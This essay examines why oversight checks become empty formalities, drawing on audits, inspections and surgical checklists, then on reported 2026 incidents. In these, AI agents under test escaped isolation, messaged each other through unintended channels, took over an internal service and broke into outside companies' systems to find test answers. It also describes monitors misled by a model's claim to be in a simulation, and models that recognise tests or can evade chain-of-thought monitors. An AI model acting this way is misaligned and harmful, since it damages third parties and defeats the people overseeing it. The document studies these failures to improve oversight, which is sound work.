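Organizations sometimes start doing what they had only pretended to do. *From ritual to reality* (Tilcsik, 2010) describes a government agency in a post-communist country that adopted a formal budgeting procedure largely for show. The agency needed staff to keep up the appearance, some of whom believed in the procedure, and in time it came to use the procedure. Similarly, a company might hire an experienced investigator to impress its regulator, then be surprised when she asks for access to the records and the authority to stop a project.

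The change can also come from above. Tim Hallett's *The Myth Incarnate* (2010) follows an American elementary school where official accountability policies had barely affected the classroom until a new principal began to enforce them. The teachers, who were used to running their own classes, reacted with distress and open conflict. Meyer and Rowan had predicted something like this when they wrote that inspection lowers morale because it withdraws the assumption of good faith.

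Each of these studies covers a single organization, so they show that a ritual can become real practice, but not how often. The change also helps only if the practice itself works. A new head who made reviewers read every record they signed could raise a team's success rate from 68% back to 95%. Enforcement would not help a team with an outdated list of warning signs, because its members already follow the list exactly and still miss seven problems in ten.

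## What field studies of audits, inspections and checklists found

Accident reports cannot show how often checks are only a formality, so researchers have also studied what certificates, audits, inspections and checklists change in ordinary factories, building sites and operating theatres. They have mostly studied harm that is common enough to count, such as injuries, pollution and complications after surgery, so their results are more reliable than any available for a function like the review team. The results vary widely, from audits that were close to worthless to inspections that cut injuries by almost a tenth.

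### Certificates for management systems

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) publishes standards for how companies manage quality (the ISO 9000 family) and their effects on the environment (ISO 14001). To get a certificate, a company chooses an outside certification body and pays it for an audit. The standards require a management system with goals, records and a way of correcting mistakes. They set no limit on faulty products or emissions, so a company can earn its certificate honestly and still perform badly.

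For *ISO 9000* (2003), management researcher Olivier Boiral held almost 50 interviews with managers and employees away from their workplaces, to hear what they thought of the quality standard when they had no reason to promote it. Many were critical, and support was often superficial. Boiral sorted the interviewees into "quality enthusiasts", dissidents, and "ceremonial integrators", who went along with the system mainly for appearances. He compared certification to a rite of passage. In a later study of nine organizations certified to ISO 14001, he again found a good deal of ceremonial behavior.

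*Symbolic adoption of ISO 9000 in small and medium-sized enterprises* drew on 65 interviews with general managers, middle managers and employees at eight Spanish firms. It traced symbolic adoption to each firm's internal circumstances, whereas the usual explanation is outside pressure. A small company might end up with a quality manual that nobody opens even if it has no demanding customer or regulator.

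These interviews are good evidence of box-ticking, though Boiral's enthusiasts suggest that some people also made serious use of the standard. But interviews can't show whether products got better or emissions fell. Aravind and Christmann (2011) came closer by measuring how thoroughly facilities had implemented ISO 14001 and comparing their environmental performance. Certified facilities as a group did no better than uncertified ones. Only those that had implemented the standard well did better than their uncertified counterparts.

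An average can hide such a split. Suppose 40 of 100 certified plants take the standard seriously and cut their emissions by 15%, while the other 60 change nothing. The average cut is 6%, which a researcher could miss among the ordinary differences between plants. All 100 plants hold the same certificate, so a customer who relies on it cannot tell which ones cut their emissions. Aravind and Christmann's result doesn't prove that careful implementation caused the improvement, because a well-run plant may both take standards seriously and pollute less for other reasons.

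Other studies have reached different conclusions about the average effect of ISO 14001. *The impact of ISO 14001 on corporate environmental performance* compared 66 Swedish manufacturers that had an environmental management system with 50 that did not, over 12 years. After allowing for improvements that firms had begun before they adopted the standard, it found no statistically significant differences in any of six environmental areas. But Nemati, Zheng and Hu (2019), in *The ISO 14001 Standard and Firms' Environmental Performance*, found that certification might reduce toxic releases at large American makers of transport equipment. Their method tries to separate the effect of the certificate from the traits that lead a plant to seek one. Large firms may have more staff to put the standard into practice, which would fit Aravind and Christmann's result, though size could matter in other ways.

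The best case for certification comes from business results. *Quality Management and Job Quality* (Levine and Toffel, 2010) studied nearly 1,000 companies in California, comparing those that adopted ISO 9001, the certifiable standard in the ISO 9000 family, with similar companies that did not. Adopters were far less likely to go out of business. Among the companies that survived, adopters had faster growth in sales, employment and average earnings. Injury rates fell slightly, but the total cost of injuries did not.

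A purely ceremonial certificate could help a company survive, because some customers buy only from certified suppliers. Levine and Toffel's results therefore show that companies benefited, but not that the quality system worked as intended. Matching also cannot remove every difference between companies, since ambitious managers may be more likely both to seek a certificate and to expand. The weak result for injuries is less surprising, because ISO 9001 is about the quality of goods and services.

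A standard aimed at injuries seems to do more to reduce them. Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel (2024) studied American workplaces certified to OHSAS 18001, a standard for managing health and safety at work. Safer workplaces were more likely to seek certification, and the researchers estimated that certification reduced injuries and illnesses by about another 20%. This is one of the stronger results in favour of a paper-heavy system, although companies chose whether to seek certification and kept their own injury records.

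### What safety auditors ask companies to fix

A safety audit usually ends with a list of corrective actions that the organization has to complete before it can close the audit. Ben Hutchinson, Sidney Dekker and Andrew Rae examined 327 corrective actions for a paper whose title calls the practice an "audit masquerade". Hutchinson said on The Safety of Work, a podcast about safety research, that audits were weakly connected to physical improvements in safety. He thought some audits were "very poorly calibrated" to finding out about day-to-day work and operational risk. A company could complete its corrective actions and be reassured while its most serious hazards remained.

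One reason is that general audit questions have to suit every organization. "Is there a written procedure for hazardous work?" makes sense for both a bakery and an oil refinery, but the answer tells an auditor little about how dangerous either one is. An auditor who has two days on site and a long list of such questions can answer most of them in the office. Missing signatures are also easy to prove, whereas an auditor who reports that the work itself is dangerous risks an argument with people who know it better.

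Hutchinson and his colleagues provide good evidence of what audits produce on paper, but corrective actions are an incomplete measure of what audits achieve. Replacing a missing document can lead to safer work later. An organization may also fix problems before the auditors arrive, and those fixes are never recorded as corrective actions. Benjamin Olken showed how strong this effect can be in a 2007 study of more than 600 Indonesian villages that were building roads with public money. Villages normally had about a 4% chance of a government audit. When Olken arranged for some of them to hear in advance that an audit was certain, the share of spending that went missing fell by about eight percentage points. To measure this, engineers dug samples out of the finished roads and compared the materials with what the villages claimed to have bought.

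People are more likely to tidy the files for a safety audit if everyone expects it and knows it will consist of checking the files. Hutchinson answered "Possibly, but it depends" when asked on The Safety of Work whether audits make work safer.

He and his colleagues also studied what accident investigators had written about earlier audits. Investigators often reason that a better audit would have found the problem and prevented the accident. Such claims are hard to test and are made with hindsight, but the reports do show that audits had failed unnoticed and that organizations had taken their clean results as evidence of safety until the accident.

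### Who pays the auditor

The clearest evidence that audits can be meaningless, and that they can be fixed, comes from the Indian state of Gujarat. Certain industrial plants there had to hire a private auditor each year to measure their pollution and report it to the state regulator. The plant chose and paid the auditor, so auditors could expect to lose clients if they reported high readings but risked very little by reporting low ones.

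Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the regulator on a two-year experiment, which they published in 2013. It covered 473 plants. The 240 in the comparison group went on hiring their own auditors. For the other 233, the researchers changed several things together:

- The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random.
- Auditors received a fixed fee from a central fund, so a plant could not reward a favourable report.
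- Independent engineers returned to some plants, chosen at random, and repeated the auditors' measurements.
- In the second year, auditors' pay also depended on how accurate these back-checks showed them to be.

Under the old arrangement, audit readings clustered suspiciously just below the legal limit. Auditors reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles of soot and dust, but independent measurements put the figure at 59%. Even if every reported violation was real, 52 of every 100 plants exceeded the limit but received a clean report. Those 52 made up 56% of the 93 plants that passed, so a clean report should have lowered a reader's estimate of the probability that a plant was breaking the law only from 59% to 56%.

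Auditors under the new arrangement were 80% less likely to report a reading as within the limit when it was not. The plants' emissions then fell by about a fifth of a standard deviation on average across the pollutants measured, with most of the reduction at the plants that had been polluting most. These plants had the most to fear because the regulator tended to reserve its harshest penalties for extreme cases. In 2015 the regulator made random assignment of auditors its policy.

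The experiment found box-ticking in one group and a real effect in the other, in the same state and often with the same audit firms. Because the researchers assigned plants to the groups at random, other differences between the groups are unlikely to explain the result. They could not fully separate the effects of the individual reforms. Central payment might have achieved little without the back-checks, since an auditor with a guaranteed fee could still save effort by inventing readings. The back-checks might also have achieved less if plants could still dismiss an auditor for an accurate report.

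Similar pressures seem to affect audits of working conditions in factories that supply international brands. Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016) analysed nearly 17,000 such audits and found that auditors reported fewer violations when the supplier, rather than the buyer, paid for the audit, when a member of the audit team had audited the factory before, and when the team had less training. The audits were not randomly assigned, so suppliers who paid might have run better factories, and returning auditors might have found fewer violations because the factory had corrected the earlier ones. But the payment result is consistent with the Gujarat experiment.

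### Inspectors who visit at random

Government inspectors are not paid by the workplaces they visit, but critics have long argued that inspections cost employers money without making workers safer. Comparing inspected workplaces with others cannot settle this, because inspectors often visit soon after an accident. An unusually bad year is usually followed by a more ordinary one, so injuries would probably fall even without a visit.

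California's workplace safety agency chose some of its inspections at random within dangerous industries. Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012) compared 409 workplaces inspected this way with 409 similar ones that the agency could have picked but did not. Relative to the uninspected workplaces, injury rates at the inspected ones fell by 9.4% and the cost of injuries fell by 26%. They found no sign that inspections reduced employment, sales or company survival, and estimated the savings at about $355,000 per inspected workplace.

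This is evidence of a real effect, though the estimate is imprecise. Injury claims depend on workers reporting their injuries, and an employer might respond to an inspector by discouraging claims. But a claim for a cut finger is usually easier to suppress than one for a crushed hand, so suppression would tend to reduce the number of injuries claimed proportionally more than their cost, whereas here costs fell proportionally more.

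The same researchers later found a similar effect in a national program. The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) randomly chose which workplaces to inspect from a list of those with high injury rates. Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2023) estimated that each inspection prevented 2.4 serious injuries over the next five years, a reduction of about 9%. They also estimated that OSHA could have prevented more than twice as many injuries with the same number of inspections if it had used machine learning to choose workplaces with more injuries to prevent.

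The effect of inspections has also changed over time. Gray and Mendeloff (2005) studied OSHA inspections of American manufacturers over two decades. Inspections that led to a penalty reduced injuries that caused lost work time by about 19% in 1979–85, 11% in 1987–91, and a statistically insignificant 1% in 1992–98. Inspections without a penalty had no effect in any of these periods. The decline appeared in nearly all types of inspection and workplace, and Gray and Mendeloff could not fully explain it. It looks like decay, but manufacturers may instead have fixed the most easily found hazards by the 1990s, leaving less for inspectors to improve. The inspections were also not random, so these figures are less reliable than those from later studies.

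More inspections do not necessarily reduce harm. In another experiment in Gujarat, published in 2018, Duflo and her colleagues had the regulator double its inspections at a randomly chosen group of plants, but those plants complied only slightly more. The regulator already chose to visit the plants it suspected of the worst pollution, and the randomly assigned extra visits went mostly to plants whose violations were too small to bring a serious penalty. The government paid for these inspections and the inspectors visited in person, but a visit without consequences gives the owner little reason to buy a filter.

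Inspectors' diligence also varies during the day. Ibanez and Toffel (2020) examined 12,017 food safety inspections by 86 inspectors in Alaska, Illinois and New Jersey. Inspectors recorded about 3% fewer violations with each successive inspection of the day. Restaurants don't become cleaner as an inspector works through the schedule, so inspectors most likely looked less thoroughly or wrote down less. By the fifth visit the shortfall would be about 12%, which is still far from box-ticking. An agency could reduce the harm by scheduling the riskiest kitchens first.

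### Surgical checklists

In 2008 the World Health Organization introduced a surgical checklist of 19 items. The surgical team goes through it aloud at three points: before anaesthesia, before the first cut and before the patient leaves the operating room. Items include confirming the patient's identity, checking for allergies, giving antibiotics on time and counting the sponges. A nurse can tick every item in a few seconds without the team doing the checks, so the list is useful for studying how the checks recorded differ from the checks done.

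| Study | Setting | Deaths before and after | Complications before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haynes and colleagues, 2009 | Eight hospitals in eight countries | 1.5%, 0.8% | 11.0%, 7.0% |
| Urbach and colleagues, 2014 | 101 hospitals in Ontario | 0.71%, 0.65% | 3.86%, 3.82% |
| Haugen and colleagues, 2015 | Two hospitals in Norway | 1.6%, 1.0% | 19.9%, 11.5% |

Haynes and his colleagues compared 3,733 patients before the checklist with 3,955 afterwards, at sites including Toronto, New Delhi, Seattle and the Tanzanian town of Ifakara. About 56 patients died in the first group and about 32 in the second. The share of patients who received all six of the basic safety steps the researchers tracked, such as antibiotics in the hour before surgery, rose from 34% to 57%. This suggests that the checklist changed what teams did, which a count of completed forms could not have shown. But the study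 had no comparison hospitals, and staff knew that researchers were watching them, so some of the improvement may have come from being observed or from other changes during the same year.

Ontario provided a much larger test when it required hospitals to report publicly how often they used a checklist. Urbach and his colleagues compared more than 109,000 operations in the three months before each hospital adopted a checklist with more than 106,000 in the three months after. The death rate fell by an amount equivalent to about 64 fewer deaths in the second period, but a drop that small could be due to chance. The odds of death after adoption were probably between 20% lower and 3% higher. The results are therefore strong evidence that simply introducing a checklist does not halve surgical deaths, but there could still be a modest benefit, which would save many lives across a whole province.

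Hospitals in Ontario reported using the checklist in nearly all operations. In an editorial published with the study, Lucian Leape, a surgeon and patient safety researcher, argued that the result was disappointing most likely because teams had not really used the checklist. That is plausible, but the same argument can be used to excuse any unfavourable result. The operations in Ontario were also less dangerous on average, so there was less harm to prevent, and many of the hospitals may already have been doing most of what the checklist required.

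Direct observation supports Leape's suspicion about the records. Levy and colleagues (2012) watched 142 operations at an American children's hospital whose records showed that every team had completed the part of the checklist due before the first cut. No team carried out all 13 items, and the average was four. Pickering and colleagues (2013) observed 294 operations at hospitals in Britain. Teams attempted the check before the first cut in 87% of operations and the check at the end of the operation in 9%. When they did the first of these checks, they covered all the information in 55% of cases.

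Patients seem to do better when surgical teams complete the whole checklist. Van Klei and colleagues (2012) studied more than 25,000 operations at a Dutch hospital and found that when the team completed the checklist, the odds of death were less than half what they were before the hospital introduced it. When the team completed only part of it, the odds were no better than before. Part of this difference probably comes from the patients' condition, because a team racing to save someone who is bleeding is more likely both to skip items and to lose the patient. Statistical adjustment can only partly correct for that.

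The Norwegian trial deals better with this problem because Haugen and his colleagues introduced the checklist to surgical specialties in random order. Some specialties were using it while others waited, so the researchers could allow for general improvements in the hospitals. Complications fell substantially. Deaths also fell, but not by a statistically significant amount, which is unsurprising with about 4,500 operations. Together with the eight-hospital study, this is good evidence that the checklist can prevent harm when staff adopt it properly. Ontario's results show that a province may gain little when it mostly counts reported use.

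Using a checklist more fully does not guarantee a better result. In a trial published in 2017, Semrau and colleagues tested a childbirth checklist at 120 health facilities in Uttar Pradesh, India. Coaches visited half of the facilities over eight months to help birth attendants use it. After two months, attendants there carried out 73% of the recommended practices, compared with 42% at the other facilities. But the share of births that ended in a death or a serious complication for the mother was almost the same, at 15.1% with the checklist and 15.3% without it. Better hygiene and closer observation may not have been enough without skilled emergency care, or the attendants may have needed to follow the practices more consistently.

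Adherence also fell after the coaching ended. By twelve months, attendants carried out 62% of the practices, still well above the 44% at the other facilities. Researchers detected the decline within months because they observed the work directly, whereas a hospital that kept only the completed forms might have missed it.

### What separates effective checks from empty ones

Who pays the checker matters most when the report can hurt the payer. The plants in Gujarat could punish an accurate auditor by hiring another, and companies can also choose their ISO certifiers. California's inspectors did not depend on clients in this way. A surgical team that completes its own checklist isn't paid for favourable answers, but it has a reason to overstate its compliance if the hospital must report the figure publicly. Paying checkers independently therefore removes one reason to report falsely but leaves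 others, such as wanting to finish early.

Repeating some of the checks deals with those other reasons. An auditor in Gujarat who invented a reading could expect that an engineer might soon measure the same chimney. In the children's hospital, nobody normally compared the ticked items with what the team had said and done, and the records stayed perfect while most of the items went undone. A re-check has to take place at the chimney or in the operating room, because rereading the form would only confirm that someone had filled it in.

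The third difference is whether the check deals with the hazard itself. An inspector can make an employer put a guard on a saw, and a surgeon who hears that the patient has not had antibiotics can delay the operation until the patient gets them. Many certificates and safety audits check only the procedure for guarding saws. That can still help, as the results for OHSAS 18001 suggest, but only if somebody follows the procedure and guards the saw. The failed trials add two conditions. The person responsible must have a reason to act on the finding, which most of the extra inspections in Gujarat did not provide. The action must also be enough to prevent the harm, and in the Uttar Pradesh facilities it apparently was not.

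## Oversight of AI agents inside AI companies

The field studies in factories and hospitals dealt with harm common enough to count. AI companies have a task closer to the review team's. They put agents through enormous numbers of training and test runs, and staff or software have to notice the few in which an agent does something dangerous. In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that their agents had broken into other organizations' computers during tests, and then published detailed accounts of what had happened and how they had found out.

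### OpenAI and Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well two of its models could carry out cyberattacks. It had turned off some of the safeguards it uses in its products so that the results would reflect the models' full abilities. The agents were supposed to work without internet access. Instead of solving the test problems, some of them broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI models and datasets, to find the answers. Some problems may have had no solution, since no model in OpenAI's runs had solved 198 of the 898.

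The table is based on the technical report that OpenAI published in August.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| About May 26 | An internal team saw an agent exchanging messages with others through an unintended channel, and agents using the internet without permission | Training and testing continued into June |
| June 27 | A security tool raised an alert, and responders traced the activity to a hacking test | On-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop |
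| July 4–5 | An internal service failed under heavy agent activity, and responders found that agents had taken control of it | OpenAI took the service offline, revoked the agents' credentials and resumed cyber tests on July 7 |
| July 8–13 | Agents got back onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face | OpenAI did not notice the breach |
| July 16–17 | Hugging Face announced a security incident | OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
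| July 19–21 | A new alert led responders to evidence that OpenAI's agents were involved | OpenAI stopped the test, told Hugging Face and disclosed the incident publicly |

People at OpenAI saw part of the problem at least three times before the breach. On June 27 the security tool raised an alert and responders correctly identified the test that caused it, but nobody halted the test. Knowing the source may have made the alert less worrying, because a test of hacking skill is supposed to produce signs of hacking. On July 5 the responders acted more firmly, but the incident response leaders still did not recognize that agents were passing messages to one another or why this mattered. Another team had observed the messages almost six weeks earlier. The responders fixed the faults they knew about, and agents were back on the internet about a day after the tests resumed.

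Claims Journal's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Probed Hugging Face for Weaknesses* (2026), a Reuters story, reports that the agents had already hijacked user accounts and probed Hugging Face as early as May. OpenAI found no evidence that its agents' activity there in late May was connected to the July breach. The earlier activity was still a near miss, and OpenAI could have learned from it two months before the breach that its agents were reaching outside systems.

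The agents left plenty of evidence. *Deviant Machines* (Lemieux and Abouzeid, 2026) cites an outside investigation that counted more than 70,000 messages among them in five days. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, told Fortune (2026) that he did not know why leading AI companies failed to analyze their agents' logs, a practice he called "101 of agent monitoring". *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (Axios, 2026) reports that people familiar with the investigation told Reuters that OpenAI had noticed the attack only after the FBI was notified.

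OpenAI conceded that, with hindsight, "some early signals identified in this report could have triggered an earlier response." To judge the June 27 decision fairly, an outsider would also need to know how many similar alerts the on-call staff had seen. Dismissing this alert would be an understandable mistake if they had correctly dismissed 200 alerts from hacking tests that year, but harder to defend if it was the first of its kind.

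On September 29, the New York Times reported that two OpenAI employees had emailed top executives months before the breach, worried that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. Executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible to release the models on time, and the employees said no extra security measures followed. Business Standard's *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026) reprints part of the article, by Sheera Frenkel, Dustin Volz and Dylan Freedman. The Straits Times (2026), which carried the article under the same headline, summarizes OpenAI's response as a statement that it is committed to safety and acts promptly on reported problems.

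The reporters saw the messages, which are stronger evidence than later recollections. The messages do not show that the monitoring the employees wanted would have prevented the breach. But the reply is a clear case of asymmetric feedback, because only the downside of a delay was visible at the time.

### What Anthropic found when it searched

On July 23, two days after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic began searching the records of its own cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) says that it stopped all such tests that day and had found three incidents by the next. Its Claude models were supposed to work in simulations without internet access. Because of a misunderstanding with the outside partner that built the tests, some of the machines were connected to the internet, and the models broke into the systems of three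 organizations. Neither Anthropic nor its partner had noticed the break-ins, and neither had the two victims that Anthropic had managed to reach by July 30.

The first scan missed the fourth incident, which dated from January. The scan had left out a whole set of transcripts, which Anthropic did not realize came from tests with internet access. Anthropic discovered the omission in August while gathering records for METR, which had agreed to investigate independently. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. Software flagged 9.2 million of them for closer review by Claude, which found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or greater severity.

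Until July 23, Anthropic knew of no such incident, although its models had been involved in at least one since January. This clean record was almost worthless as evidence, because without a search the company would probably have known of no incidents whether or not any had happened. Checking a few records at random would hardly have helped. The three incidents found first involved six of 141,006 runs, so a reviewer who read 200 runs at random would have had less than a 1% chance of seeing any of them.

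A clean result from the wider search means more, because Anthropic has some evidence that this search can find relevant incidents. But that evidence comes from only four incidents. If a scan detects each incident with probability p, it finds all four with probability p⁴, which equals 5% when p is about 47%. Finding all four again therefore rules out, with 95% confidence, only a scan that misses more than about half of such incidents. The assurance is weaker still because the people who designed the scan already knew about the four.

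In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a problem with the models' aims, because the models kept describing the real internet as a simulation. After more analysis, it concluded that the models had interpreted the evidence in ways that favored continuing, and had been reckless. It said it should not have made such strong claims based on the models' stated beliefs. Its tests before release had given no warning of misbehavior this serious.

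Lemieux and Abouzeid warn that the public record contains only incidents that somebody observed and disclosed. Anthropic's four incidents therefore do not show that its agents were worse than those of a company that has reported none. That company may have better safeguards, or it may never have looked for incidents.

### Decay, missing coverage or stronger models

Showing that these events reflect a decay in oversight requires a comparison with an earlier period when oversight worked better. OpenAI has published no figures that would allow one, such as how often on-call staff used to stop a test after an alert. The best evidence of decay is that OpenAI staff saw agents break out of their intended isolation in May and June and let the work continue, much as NASA kept flying after it found damaged O-rings. The executives who turned down stronger monitoring left it too weak, but they didn't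 weaken it further. After July 5, OpenAI tightened its controls, the opposite of what normalization of deviance predicts.

A second reading is that oversight never covered this work, so there was no earlier protection to lose. OpenAI had long used software to monitor the reasoning that models write out as they work, known as their chain of thought, but it had concentrated on models that its own staff used for coding, and much less on research and testing. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* applies to released models, and to internal models only in some cases. At Anthropic, nobody had checked that the simulations were cut off from the internet, and the first scan then left out some of the relevant records.

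The third reading is that the models became too capable for safeguards that had once been adequate. OpenAI says it designed its network controls around its understanding of the threat at the time, and its agents then found previously unknown software flaws. Weaker models might have stayed inside the same barrier for years, but that would have shown only that they were weak. METR made the same point about Anthropic's safeguards. This reading fits Anthropic's case less well, because its models used basic techniques and an internet connection that was already open.

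Under the definition used here, oversight can decay even if the safeguards stay the same, because stronger models can cause problems that are harder to stop. This differs from decay caused by fading attention or loosening standards, and it needs a different remedy, because restoring every safeguard to its condition a year earlier would still leave a company with inadequate safeguards.

At OpenAI, the second reading probably explains why the agents' early behavior attracted so little attention, and the third explains why the isolation failed. Neither explains the decision on June 27, when a tool covered the activity, raised an alert and led people to the right test. The decision could have come from normalization, pressure to finish, or an honest misjudgment of something new. OpenAI says that such behavior does not always fit its usual categories of safety or security incident, and that it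 needs to clarify who may order a stop. At Anthropic, missing coverage is the best-supported explanation.

### Learning or normalization?

Barkett and colleagues suggest a way to tell whether an AI company is changing its safety rules because it is learning or because it is normalizing risk. If it is learning, its revisions should follow new information about safety, and its thresholds should become stricter or more precise. If it is normalizing risk, revisions should follow competitive events, the language should become more permissive, and exceptions for competition should become more firmly established. They describe this as a partial test, to be applied to many revisions over time.

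In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to stop developing or releasing a model if the company's safeguards were not good enough for the model's abilities. It argued that stopping alone would do little good if competitors kept going. By the Barkett test, this looks like normalization, because the rule became more permissive and the stated reason was competition.

But Anthropic made the change openly and gave an argument for it, so it was closer to a decision than to gradual drift. The argument might also be right, since the world may be no safer if a careful company stops and less careful ones take its place. The test can suggest what prompted a change, but it cannot settle whether the change was wise.

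Anthropic said in August that its commitment to scaling AI safely had not changed. It said its guardrails prevented the kind of misbehavior that might require a pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). With the earlier commitment gone, much depends on whether Anthropic would notice if the guardrails stopped working, and the four incidents had gone unnoticed for up to seven months.

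Reports of shortened testing at OpenAI also suggest competitive pressure. In 2024, some members of its safety team felt pressured to rush tests of GPT-4 Omni to meet a May launch date, three people told reporters in a story carried by the Sun Journal. The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly "squeezed" through safety testing for GPT-4 Omni* says the company finished the tests in one week. A representative of the team responsible said it had done the tests, though in a compressed period.

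A company that shortens its testing period to meet a launch date does so for a commercial reason, but the testing does not necessarily become weaker. A company that automates its tests can run more of them in a week than it used to run in a month. To tell whether testing became less protective, an outsider would need to know which tests the team dropped, how much time it had to investigate odd results, and whether a bad result could still have delayed the launch.

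OpenAI has also made changes that look like learning. After the Hugging Face breach, it paused some training, extended its monitoring to research, and began rewriting its main safety framework, most of which dated from 2023. These changes followed new information about safety, and the first two made its practice stricter. But the breach was also a commercial and legal problem, so a company worried mainly about its reputation might have made the same changes. Customers could read about the breach in the news, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* notes that Alabama's attorney general sent OpenAI a subpoena.

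Timing alone is weak evidence that competition caused a change in safety policy. Suppose rival companies release an important model every two weeks on average, at random times. About 88% of policy changes would then come within 30 days after a release (1 − e^(−30/14) ≈ 0.88), even if competition had nothing to do with them. The test would be more convincing if readers who did not know the dates first judged whether each revision was stricter or looser, and researchers then compared those judgments with a full list of safety news and competitors' releases.

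Barkett and his colleagues also propose collecting what former employees say. In 2025 Miles Brundage, who had led policy work at OpenAI, objected to a company post that he thought required "overwhelming evidence of imminent dangers" before anyone acted (Fortune, 2025). In October 2026, three dismissed employees said OpenAI had punished them for speaking out about safety or working with outside researchers, and worried that it might retreat from a recent safety commitment. OpenAI told NPR that it had fired them for mishandling sensitive information and had not abandoned the commitment (WNYC, *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, 2026). People who leave in a dispute may be unusually critical, and those who stay may have reasons to keep quiet, so neither group is a fair sample of the staff.

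### When AI does the monitoring

OpenAI and Anthropic both use AI models to check what other models do, because people cannot read millions of transcripts. Part of the safety function is therefore software, which can also fail without any sign in daily operation.

After its four incidents, Anthropic tested whether its newer monitors would have caught the three it had studied in depth. Monitors that block actions as they happen reliably caught this kind of behavior. Monitors that read a model's reasoning afterward caught two of the incidents but missed the one that worried Anthropic most. In that incident, the model Claude Mythos 5 had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation, and the monitor treated this as true and judged that the model's actions did no real harm.

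The monitor made much the same mistake as a nurse who hears a colleague's answer before double-checking a dose. A second copy of the monitor would probably not help, because it would read the same explanation. In daily use the failure would have been silent, since the monitor would have treated the run as harmless. Anthropic could discover the weakness because it already knew what the model had done.

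Such monitors also depend on models writing out their reasoning. Transformer reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra relies on written reasoning less than earlier models did. Tomek Korbak, one of the employees OpenAI later dismissed, said he was "deeply worried" by the trend because the company had no good substitute for this kind of monitoring.

### Pauses and stop rules

In August, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for successful results. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributes the pause partly to the Hugging Face incident and partly to early evidence that Astra might be dangerously good at cyberattacks. After a research model gained limited internet access, the company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1.

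The technical report on Hugging Face also describes a new stop rule. Software now monitors models' chain of thought in training and testing as well as in coding, and its most serious alerts page staff at any hour. If staff cannot establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false, the company expects them to pause the work. On June 27 the test continued because nobody thought it had to stop. The new rule puts the burden of proof on those who want to continue, as the *Challenger* engineers had needed NASA to do.

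Whether the rule requires a pause depends largely on what counts as a false alert. The activity on June 27 was real, so a strict reading would have required one. But a tired responder could still dismiss signs of hacking during a hacking test as a false alarm. OpenAI is defining which behaviors require escalation and building a way to end tests automatically if nobody answers a page.

OpenAI is also developing a tool that would let responders halt every test of a given type across the company. This would shorten the delay between deciding to stop tests and stopping them, but that delay was not the problem in June. Clear responsibility for making the decision would probably have mattered more, and OpenAI has promised to establish that too.

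The early evidence is encouraging but weak. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the Hugging Face breach, although a known incident is easier to catch than a new one. OpenAI also built a test based on the incident, in which a model faces a difficult or impossible task. According to OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Astra*, GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the breach, went beyond its authorized target in 48% of cases without production safeguards, while Astra did so in 0%. Astra could still fail at a rate too low for the test to detect.

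Astra also recognizes tests more often than its predecessor did. Transformer reports that the outside evaluator Apollo Research found its results harder to interpret because of this. If a model behaves better when it detects a test, a perfect score is weaker evidence of how it behaves at other times. OpenAI has found that models of Astra's class could evade its chain-of-thought monitors under adversarial conditions, though it judges Astra less likely than Sol to break safety restrictions overall.

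The new monitoring also uses a lot of compute, 20% according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*, and managers will see that figure whenever they plan a training run. After a quiet year, someone may reasonably propose monitoring fewer runs or raising the threshold for paging someone.

By December 2026 the oldest of these reforms were about four months old. The September pause shows that OpenAI was willing to stop work at least once after the breach. But the pharmaceutical companies described earlier also paid more attention to safety after serious errors, then turned to other goals. Strict rules and a readiness to pause are therefore likely in these months whether the reforms last or fade. A pause in 2028, after a quiet year and just before an important release, would be much better evidence that they had lasted.

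## Ways to keep an invisible function working

Most remedies for decay supply something that daily work leaves out. Managers can give a review team artificial problems to make up for the lack of real ones. They can pool reports of near misses from many workplaces, or take decisions about the team away from people who see only its costs. The evidence for these remedies varies widely, and each can decay too.

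### Seeded tests

A seeded test is a remedy for low exposure. Someone outside the review team writes a record with a serious problem, adds it to the real ones, and notes whether the reviewers object. She keeps a list of the planted records so that she can withdraw each one before anyone acts on it. In a hospital, for example, a false drug order must never reach a patient.

Suppose she plants 60 cases in a year and the team catches 57. The measured catch rate is 95%, but a somewhat better or worse team could have had the same score by chance. The usual 95% confidence interval for the true catch rate is 86% to 99%. A team with a true rate of 86% would catch 57 or more only about 2.5% of the time, and a team with a true rate of 99% would catch 57 or fewer about as rarely. Planting more cases narrows the interval.

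| Cases planted | Cases caught | 95% confidence interval | Accidents at the low end of the interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 19 | 75% to 99.9% | One in 20 years |
| 60 | 57 | 86% to 99% | One in 36 years |
| 200 | 190 | 91% to 98% | One in 56 years |

Planted test cases can measure a team's catch rate much faster than real problems can. If real problems arise about once every five years, the team would need 300 years to meet 60 of them. Ten years without an accident favor a 95% catch rate over an 80% one by a likelihood ratio of only 1.35 to 1, while catching 57 of 60 planted cases favors it by about 280 to 1.

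Sixty cases a year also reveal decay more reliably than the twenty in the earlier example. If managers investigate whenever the team misses seven or more, they would needlessly investigate a team at full strength in about 3% of years. They would investigate a team that had slipped to catching 85% of cases in about 82% of years, compared with about 35% under the earlier pass mark.

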